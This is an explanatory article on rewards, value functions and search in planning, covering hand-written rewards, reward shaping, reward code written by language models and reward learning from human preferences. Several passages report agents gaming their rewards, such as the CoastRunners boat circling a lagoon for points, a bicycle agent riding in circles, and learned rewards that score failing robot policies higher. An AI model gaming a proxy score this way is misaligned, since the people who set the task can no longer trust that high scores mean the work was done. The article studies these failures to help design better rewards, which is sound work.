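# Learned reward models and hand-specified objectives in planning and search

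## What do reward, value, policy and search mean?

In artificial intelligence, planning and search are ways of considering several courses of action before committing to one. A chess program compares lines of play before it moves, and a language model can draft a dozen answers to a question and return only one. Every such method needs a numerical score for each option so that it can choose among them.

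The *true objective* is whatever the people who build a system want it to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. A *proxy* is any score the program uses in place of the true objective. In chess the two are nearly the same, since the aim is to win and a few lines of code can recognise checkmate. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a medical question, so engineers usually train a neural network to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions as the score. They can also run the system without a scoring function and judge what it does.

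This choice matters more when search is involved. A flawed score does limited harm when there are only two options, but among ten thousand, it is much more likely that at least one will score far above its worth.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (any program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

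### A corridor worth 0.81

The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its five parts: the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition rule that assigns probabilities to the next state, a reward function that returns one number for each transition, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

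An agent in a start state has two actions. One gives a reward of 0.7 immediately and ends the episode. The other leads into a corridor, where the first two steps give a reward of 0 and the third gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing is random, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The *reward* is the number attached to a single transition. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along a whole path:

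G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The near reward has a return of 0.7. The corridor has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so it is better by 0.11, although an agent that compared only immediate rewards would never enter it. The result also depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.8, the corridor's return is only 0.64, so the near reward is better. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.84. Whoever picks γ therefore decides part of the objective.

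A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It may involve chance, and in modern systems it is often a neural network. A language model, for example, is a policy for choosing the next word. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that search researchers call a policy a contingency plan or a strategy, and that they usually minimise a cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a reward. The two problems are equivalent when the cost is defined as the negative of the reward.

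The *value function* gives the total future reward, discounted as above, expected from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there. For an agent that always walks on, the last square of the corridor has a value of 1, the square before it has a value of 0.9, and entering the corridor is worth 0.81. For an agent that flips a coin at the start, the start state is worth 0.755, halfway between 0.7 and 0.81.

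The value of a state depends on the policy being followed. Suppose the corridor had a side door on its first square that led to no reward, and a careless policy took that door half the time. Under that policy, entering the corridor would be worth only 0.405. This value is correct, but a planner that used it would turn away from the best path available.

An *environment model* is a function that predicts what follows an action. In the example, it is a map with the payments marked on it. An agent that has the map can calculate the figure of 0.81 without taking a step, instead of having to explore first. People can write an environment model by hand, as with the rules of chess, or train one from experience. Planning is search through an environment model.

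### Where the score enters a search

Best-of-N is the simplest method in wide use. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for language models as sampling N complete answers, scoring each one, and outputting the answer with the highest score. The policy that generates the answers is called the *reference policy*. Because the answers are scored only after they are complete, the score cannot affect how they are written, and the method can only choose among what the reference policy produces. If that policy enters the corridor half the time, the probability that at least one of five samples enters it is about 97 percent. If it enters one time in a hundred, the probability is about 5 percent, and even a perfectly accurate score is of little help.

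Beam search applies the score earlier, to unfinished answers. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes a version that holds k partial solutions, or beams. At each step, the search extends each beam in n ways, scores all nk results with a verifier, keeps the best k and discards the rest. When the beams are complete, it outputs the one with the highest accumulated score. If k and n are both 4, the search scores sixteen partial solutions at every step and discards twelve. The verifier is often a *process reward model* (PRM), a learned model that scores each step of a solution and not only its final answer. The search cannot return to a discarded beam, so a partial solution that scores too low at an early step is lost. With a beam width of one, the search would drop the corridor at the first step if it ranked actions by immediate reward,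 but would keep it if it ranked them by value under the best policy.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that the success of beam search can depend heavily on the choice of value function. If the search is guided by the exact value of the best possible completion, it finds a highest-reward answer at any width, even width one, which is ordinary greedy decoding. The paper also constructs a case where the guide is an exact value function that averages over the reference policy's continuations. In that case, beam search fails at every width up to 2^(H/2−1), where H is the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time). For an answer of only 20 tokens, that means every width up to 512. The search fails even though the guide is accurate, because the guide measures the average reward of the reference policy's continuations rather than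 the best reward achievable. The case is artificial, so it shows that this failure is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

Best-of-N and beam search are closely related. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) treats both as tree searches that differ in how much text each node holds. In best-of-N, each node is a whole solution, and using smaller pieces of text makes the tree deeper. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) likewise describes best-of-N as a beam search of depth one and width N. Designers can also vary how many steps the search looks ahead before it scores a fragment, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tests this setting alongside beam width.

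Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly, spending more simulations on branches that have scored well. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of versions that use neural networks, divides each simulation into four phases. Selection moves down from the present situation to the edge of the tree. In a common variant, UCT, it picks the action at each node with the highest sum of its win rate so far and a bonus that shrinks as that action is visited more often. Expansion adds new nodes at the edge, evaluation estimates how good they are, and backpropagation carries the estimates up the path and updates the running averages. The score enters at evaluation and, through those averages, affects every later selection. The bonus lets MCTS return to a branch that scored badly at first, which the beam search above cannot do.

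### Four scores that people confuse

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that runs MCTS over a learned model of its environment. It runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero is a useful example here because it uses several kinds of score, and because its designers use "reward model" in a sense that readers of the language-model literature will not expect.

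A *hand-specified objective* is a reward or check that people write as an explicit rule. In MuZero's board games, the reward at the end of the game is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This rule isn't fitted to data, so it has no estimation error, but it can still be the wrong rule. If the designer of the corridor problem had typed 0.9 for the near payment instead of 0.7, every competent planner would take it, and a more thorough planner would take it more reliably. No amount of search through the model can expose the mistake, because the planner scores plans by the rule as written.

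People learn a reward function from data when they cannot write one by hand. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function is given as part of the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the true reward function is unknown and a separate process estimates it from people's responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the field to problems that were hard to specify, and calls the resulting signal at best a proxy. A *reward model* is a function fitted to data, usually human comparisons between pairs of outputs, that predicts how good an outcome or response is. It overrates some options and underrates others, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring option is more likely to keep an overrated one. The model is also hard to check because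 the environment never reveals the true reward. The only remedy is to collect more human judgements, which also contain errors.

In the planning literature, "reward model" often means a network that predicts a reward the environment already supplies. For example, MuZero plans by evaluating imagined moves in Atari games, so Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one of the network's outputs to predict the points a move would bring, using the points that real moves had brought. "Reward predictor" is a clearer name for this kind of model. It doesn't have to infer anyone's preferences, and each real step supplies the correct number to compare with the prediction. A reward predictor can be badly wrong about situations the agent has never visited, but the agent can visit them and observe the actual rewards.

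A *value estimate* predicts a sum of future rewards rather than the reward of one transition. In board games, MuZero's value output is trained on the final result. In Atari, it is trained on the rewards of the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the value after those steps. The value estimate therefore depends on a policy, unlike the reward, and can become outdated when the policy changes.

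The formula by which MuZero passes results up its tree shows how differently these errors travel. For a simulation that reaches a leaf n steps below the root, the estimated return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

where each r is a predicted reward and v is the value estimate at the leaf. Errors in reward enter at every step and can add up. Suppose a reward predictor rates each of the three corridor rewards 0.05 too low and gets the near payment right. The corridor's estimated return falls to about 0.67, and the planner takes the 0.7, even though each error was less than half the margin between the two options.

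The planner uses the value estimate once, at the leaf, and the discount shrinks its error. If the estimate for the first corridor square is 0.05 too low, the planner still computes 0.765 for the corridor and chooses correctly. An error of 0.15 lowers the figure to 0.675 and flips the decision. Looking one square further, with the same error there, gives 0.689, which is still too low to choose correctly. Looking to the end of the corridor gives 0.81, because no value estimate remains in the sum, but this works only if the rewards and the environment model are exact. MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero met that condition in board games because it searched with a simulator of the rules. Wherever its search reached the end of a game, the simulator's result replaced the network's estimate. MuZero uses its network's value throughout, even at the end of a game. Work on *value equivalence* examines how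 accurate its model then has to be. Value equivalence requires a model to yield the right values, whether or not it reproduces the environment in detail.

MCTS averages the returns of many simulations, which reduces the effect of one badly scored leaf but does not correct a bias that all the leaves share. Such a bias arises easily when one kind of score is learned from another. For example, a value function trained on a learned reward model will, if training goes well, reproduce that model's errors in its own predictions. It can pass every test of how accurately it predicts return and still lead the search toward unwanted outcomes.

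### Judging a policy by running it

*Direct policy evaluation* means running a policy and scoring or comparing what it does, without using a fitted reward or value function. For the coin-flipping agent at the mouth of the corridor, this could mean running it a hundred times and averaging the returns. The average will usually be within about 0.01 of the true value of 0.755. Someone still has to decide what counts as a good result, by reading off the payments, counting wins, or asking people which of two systems served them better. But the evaluation avoids the errors a learned function would introduce by estimating the result.

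Direct evaluation takes many runs because each one reveals little. Telling apart two game-playing policies that win 50 and 52 percent of their games takes several thousand games for each policy, and the result does not identify the moves that made the difference. Direct evaluation also comes too late to guide a single decision, unless the agent has an environment model in which it can try actions first. Early MCTS programs used such a model to play the game to its end from each new leaf with a quick, crude policy and record who won. Later programs used a value network in place of this small direct evaluation.

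A planner can therefore use an exact rule, a learned reward, a reward predictor, a value estimate or the record of actual runs, and most working systems combine several. Almost any score works for the corridor because it has only two paths. It is harder to determine how much search each score allows before the highest-scoring option is no longer the best one. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* notes that earlier studies of language models had established that more search can help, but had not characterised when it stops helping.

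## When can an objective be written down exactly?

In a few domains, the score used to guide a search is the objective itself, so more search does no harm. A chess program that searches a thousand times longer still cannot find a checkmate that fails to count as a win. The same is true of formal proof, where a program called a proof checker confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A proof that the checker accepts is still a proof even if it is ugly and no mathematician would have written it.

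In chess and theorem proving, the rule itself defines success. Checking a proof, like recognising checkmate, usually takes far less work than finding one, so a search can test every finished candidate. An exact rule is no use inside a search if it takes too long to apply. If the rule were whether a patient is still alive ten years after treatment, engineers would replace it with a quicker, less exact measure.

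These rules apply only to finished games and complete proofs, so a program that stops partway still needs a value estimate. If someone mistranslates a theorem into the formal language, a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Developers of language models use a similar rule when they reward code for passing tests, but tests cover only some of the inputs the code will receive.

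### A boat race scored by targets

For most goals no such rule exists, so engineers use a proxy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known failure. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progressing around it. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

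The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The assumption was reasonable. People who play a racing game mostly try to race, so their scores were probably a fair guide to how well they raced. The agent had no such tendency, and it found a part of the game where points did not depend on racing. Nobody could have detected the problem from the score alone, because the agent scored higher than the human players.

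### Sparse rewards and the hints designers add

The obvious fix is to give a reward of 1 for finishing the race and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this kind of reward *sparse* because it is 0 for almost every transition. It matches the goal well but is hard to learn from. Suppose reaching a goal takes ten correct moves in a row, with four choices each time. A learner that starts by moving at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, and every failed attempt will get the same reward of 0.

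Designers therefore add intermediate rewards that guide the learner towards the intended behaviour, a practice known as *reward shaping*. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars, including all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and judged that 13 used shaping. Some of the rewards encouraged staying near the centre of the lane or passing other vehicles, and one penalised changing lanes. Good drivers often behave in these ways, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

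Knox and colleagues then studied ten of the papers in detail, writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten reward functions were specified well enough to calculate the total reward for two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total.

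The two that passed could still be far too tolerant of risk. Suppose a reward pays 100 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. A policy that crashes on half its trips averages zero, so any policy that crashes slightly less often scores better than leaving the car parked. To put the break-even point at one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 10 million. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even point for all nine rewards and converted it to kilometres per crash. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would approve a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply.)

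One practical argument for mild penalties is that if the penalty for crashing is too large, a learner that still drives badly may score best by never moving, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving gets better. Their calculation covers only the rewards, and a policy trained on one of them may be less reckless than the reward allows. But a planner that chose between the two imaginary trips by score would pick the crash under seven of the nine rewards.

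*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general measure that scores a reward function by how well its ranking of possible behaviour agrees with a person's preferences. The paper warns that the measure can mislead designers if people report their preferences inaccurately.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written down a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. This practice extends beyond driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92 percent of the 24 reinforcement-learning experts surveyed said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

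Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward tuned with one learning algorithm would still work with another. They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

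They tested 5,196 of these reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. They ranked the functions by how well the resulting agents did on the true objective, then changed the discount factor γ or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12. They would have been close to 1 if the same reward functions worked well in every setting. One reward function scored between about 5,000 and 20,000 over training at γ = 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. A smaller test of 107 reward functions with four different algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

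Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour each to design a reward, choose an algorithm and train an agent in the same world. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, so nobody needed shaping, yet 97 percent used it. Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task for at least one placement of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

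The interviews suggest why. Most participants rated how good each situation was and gave little thought to how the ratings would add up over time. One gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the optimal policy under this reward is to keep drinking indefinitely, because an agent that stays beside the water collects 0.3 on most steps, while walking to the food risks a run of −1s.

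Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. This is weaker evidence, because they counted a reward as overfitted if any reward the participant had tried and rejected did much better than the one they chose with any one of three standard algorithms, which gave each person several chances to fail. The participants were mostly graduate students and advanced undergraduates, and the study used a single toy problem. The failures to encode the task are harder to dismiss, because real tasks have far more than four situations to score. They also support the proposal in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) to treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants and not as a full statement of it.

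### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the learner. But the second reward can change the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

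Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a bonus must take to rule this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem says that the optimal policies with this bonus are exactly the optimal policies without it. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path that starts in s₀ and ends in sₙ:

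(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts every policy's return equally and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

A small example has three states: a start A, a halfway point B and a goal G, where the episode ends. From A the agent can move only to B. From B it can move to G for a reward of 1 or back to A for a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. To speed up learning, a designer might add a flat bonus of 0.5 for every move from A to B, or could instead set the potential Φ to 0.5 at B and 0 at A and G. The table gives the reward for each move under each scheme, and the return from A of the two policies that matter.

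| | No shaping | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return from going straight to G | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Return from moving between A and B forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, an agent that never reaches the goal receives almost twice as much reward as one that goes straight there. With the potential-based bonus, the agent loses on the way from B to A what it gained from A to B, so it gains nothing from the loop.

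Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added bonus has this guarantee. Another kind of bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. In the example, a flat bonus below about 0.21 is safe because the loop then yields less reward than the goal. But the safe limit depends on the details of the task, and it falls to about 0.02 if γ rises to 0.99. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

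The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which in the example gives Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1. The two correct moves then earn a shaped reward of exactly 0 and the step back to A earns −0.19, so an agent that looked only at immediate rewards would choose correctly. Designers use estimates because writing down the ideal potential would require having already solved the problem. Klassen describes a grid world from the original paper in which moves succeed 80 percent of the time. The potential there is minus the approximate number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials built into its initial value estimates. Such shaping can therefore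 speed up learning without changing the goal.

DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets in the boat race acted as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and that they changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to circling. That diagnosis is fair, but the theorem alone would not have fixed the boat's behavior. It applies only when someone has already written down the objective that shaping should preserve, and nobody had written a reward for finishing.

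### Reward code from language models

If people write poor rewards by trial and error, a program might do the trials faster. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-4 to write a reward function in Python, given the source code of a simulated robot environment and a one-line description of the task. The system generated 16 candidate rewards, trained a policy on each and kept the reward whose policy did best. It then prompted GPT-4 for 16 revisions, with a record of how the value of each component of that reward had changed during training. Each run lasted five rounds, and each task had five runs. The resulting rewards beat the benchmark designers' own rewards on 83 percent of the 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent.

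The comparison is between the best reward from a large search and a single human reward per task, so some of the advantage comes from the number of attempts. Eureka also still needed a hand-specified objective. It used a task score written by people to choose among the shaped rewards that GPT-4 wrote, and for 20 of the tasks that score only measured success or failure. The search didn't select for anything the score left out. Ma and colleagues had someone describe in words how a simulated humanoid's running should improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new runner was slightly slower, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the one trained on the best original reward.

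Many variants followed, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of them on simulated robot tasks with equal training budgets. They performed similarly, although REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of just one, was strongest on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method was consistently ahead. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

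The same study found faults in the human-written scores that served as the standard. On two tasks that asked a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on their judgment. They wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable scores. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

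Some newer systems replace the human-written score with a vision-language model that judges pictures of the robot at work. The study's own version of this approach outranked every earlier method except REvolve, although the researchers had used benchmark scores on four tasks to develop it. Contact force and exact speed are also hard to see in a video, and the researchers expect a model to have the same difficulty as human raters. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation, but at only 0.36 on care tasks such as scratching and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks.

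Writing a reward is harder still in medicine, because researchers can't test dozens of candidates on patients and keep the one with the highest survival rate. *medR* (2026) reports that language models consistently wrote poor reward code directly from clinical prompts. For sepsis, a reward written with GPT-5 scored 0.73 on the paper's survival measure but only 0.50 on its competence measure. The paper attributes the low competence score to inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. It compares these rewards with its own potential-based method, so the size of the gap between them needs independent confirmation.

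## How is a reward learned from preferences?

Most people could not write a formula for a good backflip, but they can usually tell which of two attempts is better. In preference learning, people compare pairs of behaviours, and a program fits a reward function that would explain their answers. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on the fitted function as if it were the real reward.

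Researchers had done this on small problems for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with deep neural networks. Their system runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the recorded behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two can't be compared.
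3. The program refits the reward function to the answers collected so far.

(A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward function and fits the policy to the comparisons directly.)

### One comparison by hand

To fit a reward, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

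Here r(A) is the predicted reward summed over clip A. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a larger gap makes the answer more predictable. Elo ratings in chess similarly turn a difference in points into a chance of winning.

Suppose the current reward function gives clip A a total of 1.2 and clip B a total of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. Maximum likelihood means choosing the rewards that make the observed answers as probable as possible, so the program adjusts the two totals to raise the probability of the answer it received. The adjustment is proportional to the error, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of that answer. If the person picks A, the error is 0.31, and a step of that size changes the totals to 1.51 and 0.09. The predicted probability for A rises to 0.81. If the person picks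 B, the error is 0.69, the totals become 0.51 and 1.09, and the probability for A falls to 0.36. In practice the program adjusts the weights of a neural network, which also changes the scores of similar clips.

When many people compare the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first option. If seven people in ten prefer A to B, the gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. If seven in ten also prefer B to C, the gap between A and C is 1.69, and the model predicts that 84 percent of people would choose A over C, although nobody has compared them.

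If all ten people choose A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap fits best. Christiano and colleagues therefore penalised large network weights. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which gives every answer a predicted probability of at least 5 percent. Otherwise, one accidental click on a pair with a gap of 10 would have a predicted probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the program would distort many other scores to accommodate it.

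### When the learned reward trained better

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Every task had a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure results. People answered 700 queries for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. Answering took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task, and the queries covered less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

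On the robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. The games were harder. Some agents learned from computer-generated labels, which always favoured the clip with more true reward. These agents matched or came close to ordinary training on Pong and BeamRider, but not on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human labels, the agent failed to finish the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also worked for goals that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

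Some agents learned better from the fitted reward than from the true one. In the driving game Enduro, the score depends on overtaking other cars, which an agent exploring at random rarely does. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent received useful reward much earlier and outperformed the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 1,400 computer-generated labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, human labels worked much better than computer-generated ones, apparently because raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

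This is the strongest early evidence that an estimated reward can help even when an exact one exists, but its scope is narrow. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, and a different algorithm trained on Enduro's true score did about as well. The learned reward was easier to learn from, like the shaped rewards that designers write by hand, but it was no closer to the objective than the true reward. A planner that can search to the end of an episode has less need for a reward that is easier to learn from.

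People may supply this shaping without intending to. Suppose each step in a task gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and people compare two two-step clips, one heading towards the goal and one heading away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the model above predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the clip that heads towards the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people judge by *regret*, which is how much return the agent's choices in the clip lost compared with the best possible choices. The clip heading towards the goal has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back.

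In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that when people judge by regret but the program assumes they add up rewards, the program learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*. This is the shaped reward that the ideal potential produces, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. In 100 small grid worlds, agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated preferences than from the true reward. This is a plausible explanation for Enduro, but it can't explain the result with 1,400 computer-generated labels, because those labels did come from summed rewards. For that case, Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitting process gives positive reward to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward.

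### Different rewards that fit the same answers

The formula depends only on the difference between two totals, so adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change its predictions about clips of equal length. Comparisons between such clips therefore cannot reveal a constant error in the learned reward, but that error can change the best policy. In the corridor problem, the corridor is worth 0.81 and the near payment 0.7. If the learned reward is 0.1 too low on every step, these values fall to 0.54 and 0.6, so the agent wrongly chooses the near payment.

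Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of varying length, which they did mainly because the way an episode ends can reveal the task. Knox and colleagues suggest that comparisons include the steps after an episode ends, which have a reward of 0. In their grid worlds, this brought the constant closer to its proper value but did not fully correct it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding simulated comparisons to address such ambiguity led to near-optimal behaviour more often on all of its sets of human preferences.

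Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how much about the reward would remain ambiguous with unlimited preference data. If people compare clips of every length, including an empty clip, and make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, their answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If they compare only whole episodes, their answers do not determine the reward of transitions the agent can never reach, and the remaining rewards are known only up to a potential-based shaping term, which does not affect the best policy.

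Raters who never made mistakes would provide less information than raters who sometimes do, because their rankings would show only the order of the returns. Suppose three episodes have returns of 0, 1 and 3, or 0, 2 and 3. An error-free rater would rank them the same way in both cases. But suppose an agent must choose between the middle episode and a coin flip between the other two, which is worth 1.5 on average. It should take the coin flip in the first case and the middle episode in the second. A rater whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the middle episode to the worst one 73 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second, so the frequency of errors indicates the size of the gap.

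Real errors have other causes, which weakens this result. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone, however many are collected, cannot separate what people value from how closely they were paying attention and what they choose by default. If 70 percent of raters choose A, they may have read carefully and had a mild preference, read carelessly and had a strong one, or had no preference and chosen the first option out of habit.

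*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that learned scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data do not determine whether a particular poem should score higher than a particular recipe. This is harmless when a search chooses among answers to one prompt, but it is a problem when someone compares scores across prompts.

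Ambiguity in a learned reward that is harmless in training can become harmful when the environment changes. If a locked door kept a robot away from the stairs during training, no clip showed the robot on them, so its learned reward for using the stairs depends on how the network happens to generalise. Once someone unlocks the door, that reward affects the robot's plans.

Regret causes another difficulty because it depends on what the training environment allowed. In the corridor problem, the optimal advantage is −0.11 for taking the near payment and 0 for each step along the corridor. Both this function and the true reward favour the corridor. If a wall then blocks the corridor just before the final payment, the agent should take the near payment of 0.7 under the true reward. Under a learned function that still assigns −0.11 to that action and 0 to each step, it would walk towards the dead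 end.

Skalse and colleagues study data that depend on the reward only through the values of actions in the training environment, such as expert demonstrations. They prove that if an action leads to next states with different probabilities in a new environment, then for any expected reward chosen for that action there, some reward function gives it that value and still fits the original data perfectly. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the state that follows an action. Simpler reward functions leave less ambiguity.

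### High accuracy and failed tasks

A new policy can expose the same kind of disagreement even if the environment never changes. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that predicts unseen comparisons well but produces poor behaviour when an agent optimises it.

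One study used three simulated robot tasks with known rewards: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers trained an expert policy on each true reward, added varying amounts of random action to produce good and bad attempts, and labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts according to the true reward. A neural network learned a reward from these labels. The researchers tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from separate attempts, then trained new policies on it for a million steps.

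| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned reward given to the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that in every task, the policy that performed worse had the higher learned reward. This rules out the explanation that the learning algorithm failed to optimise the learned reward.

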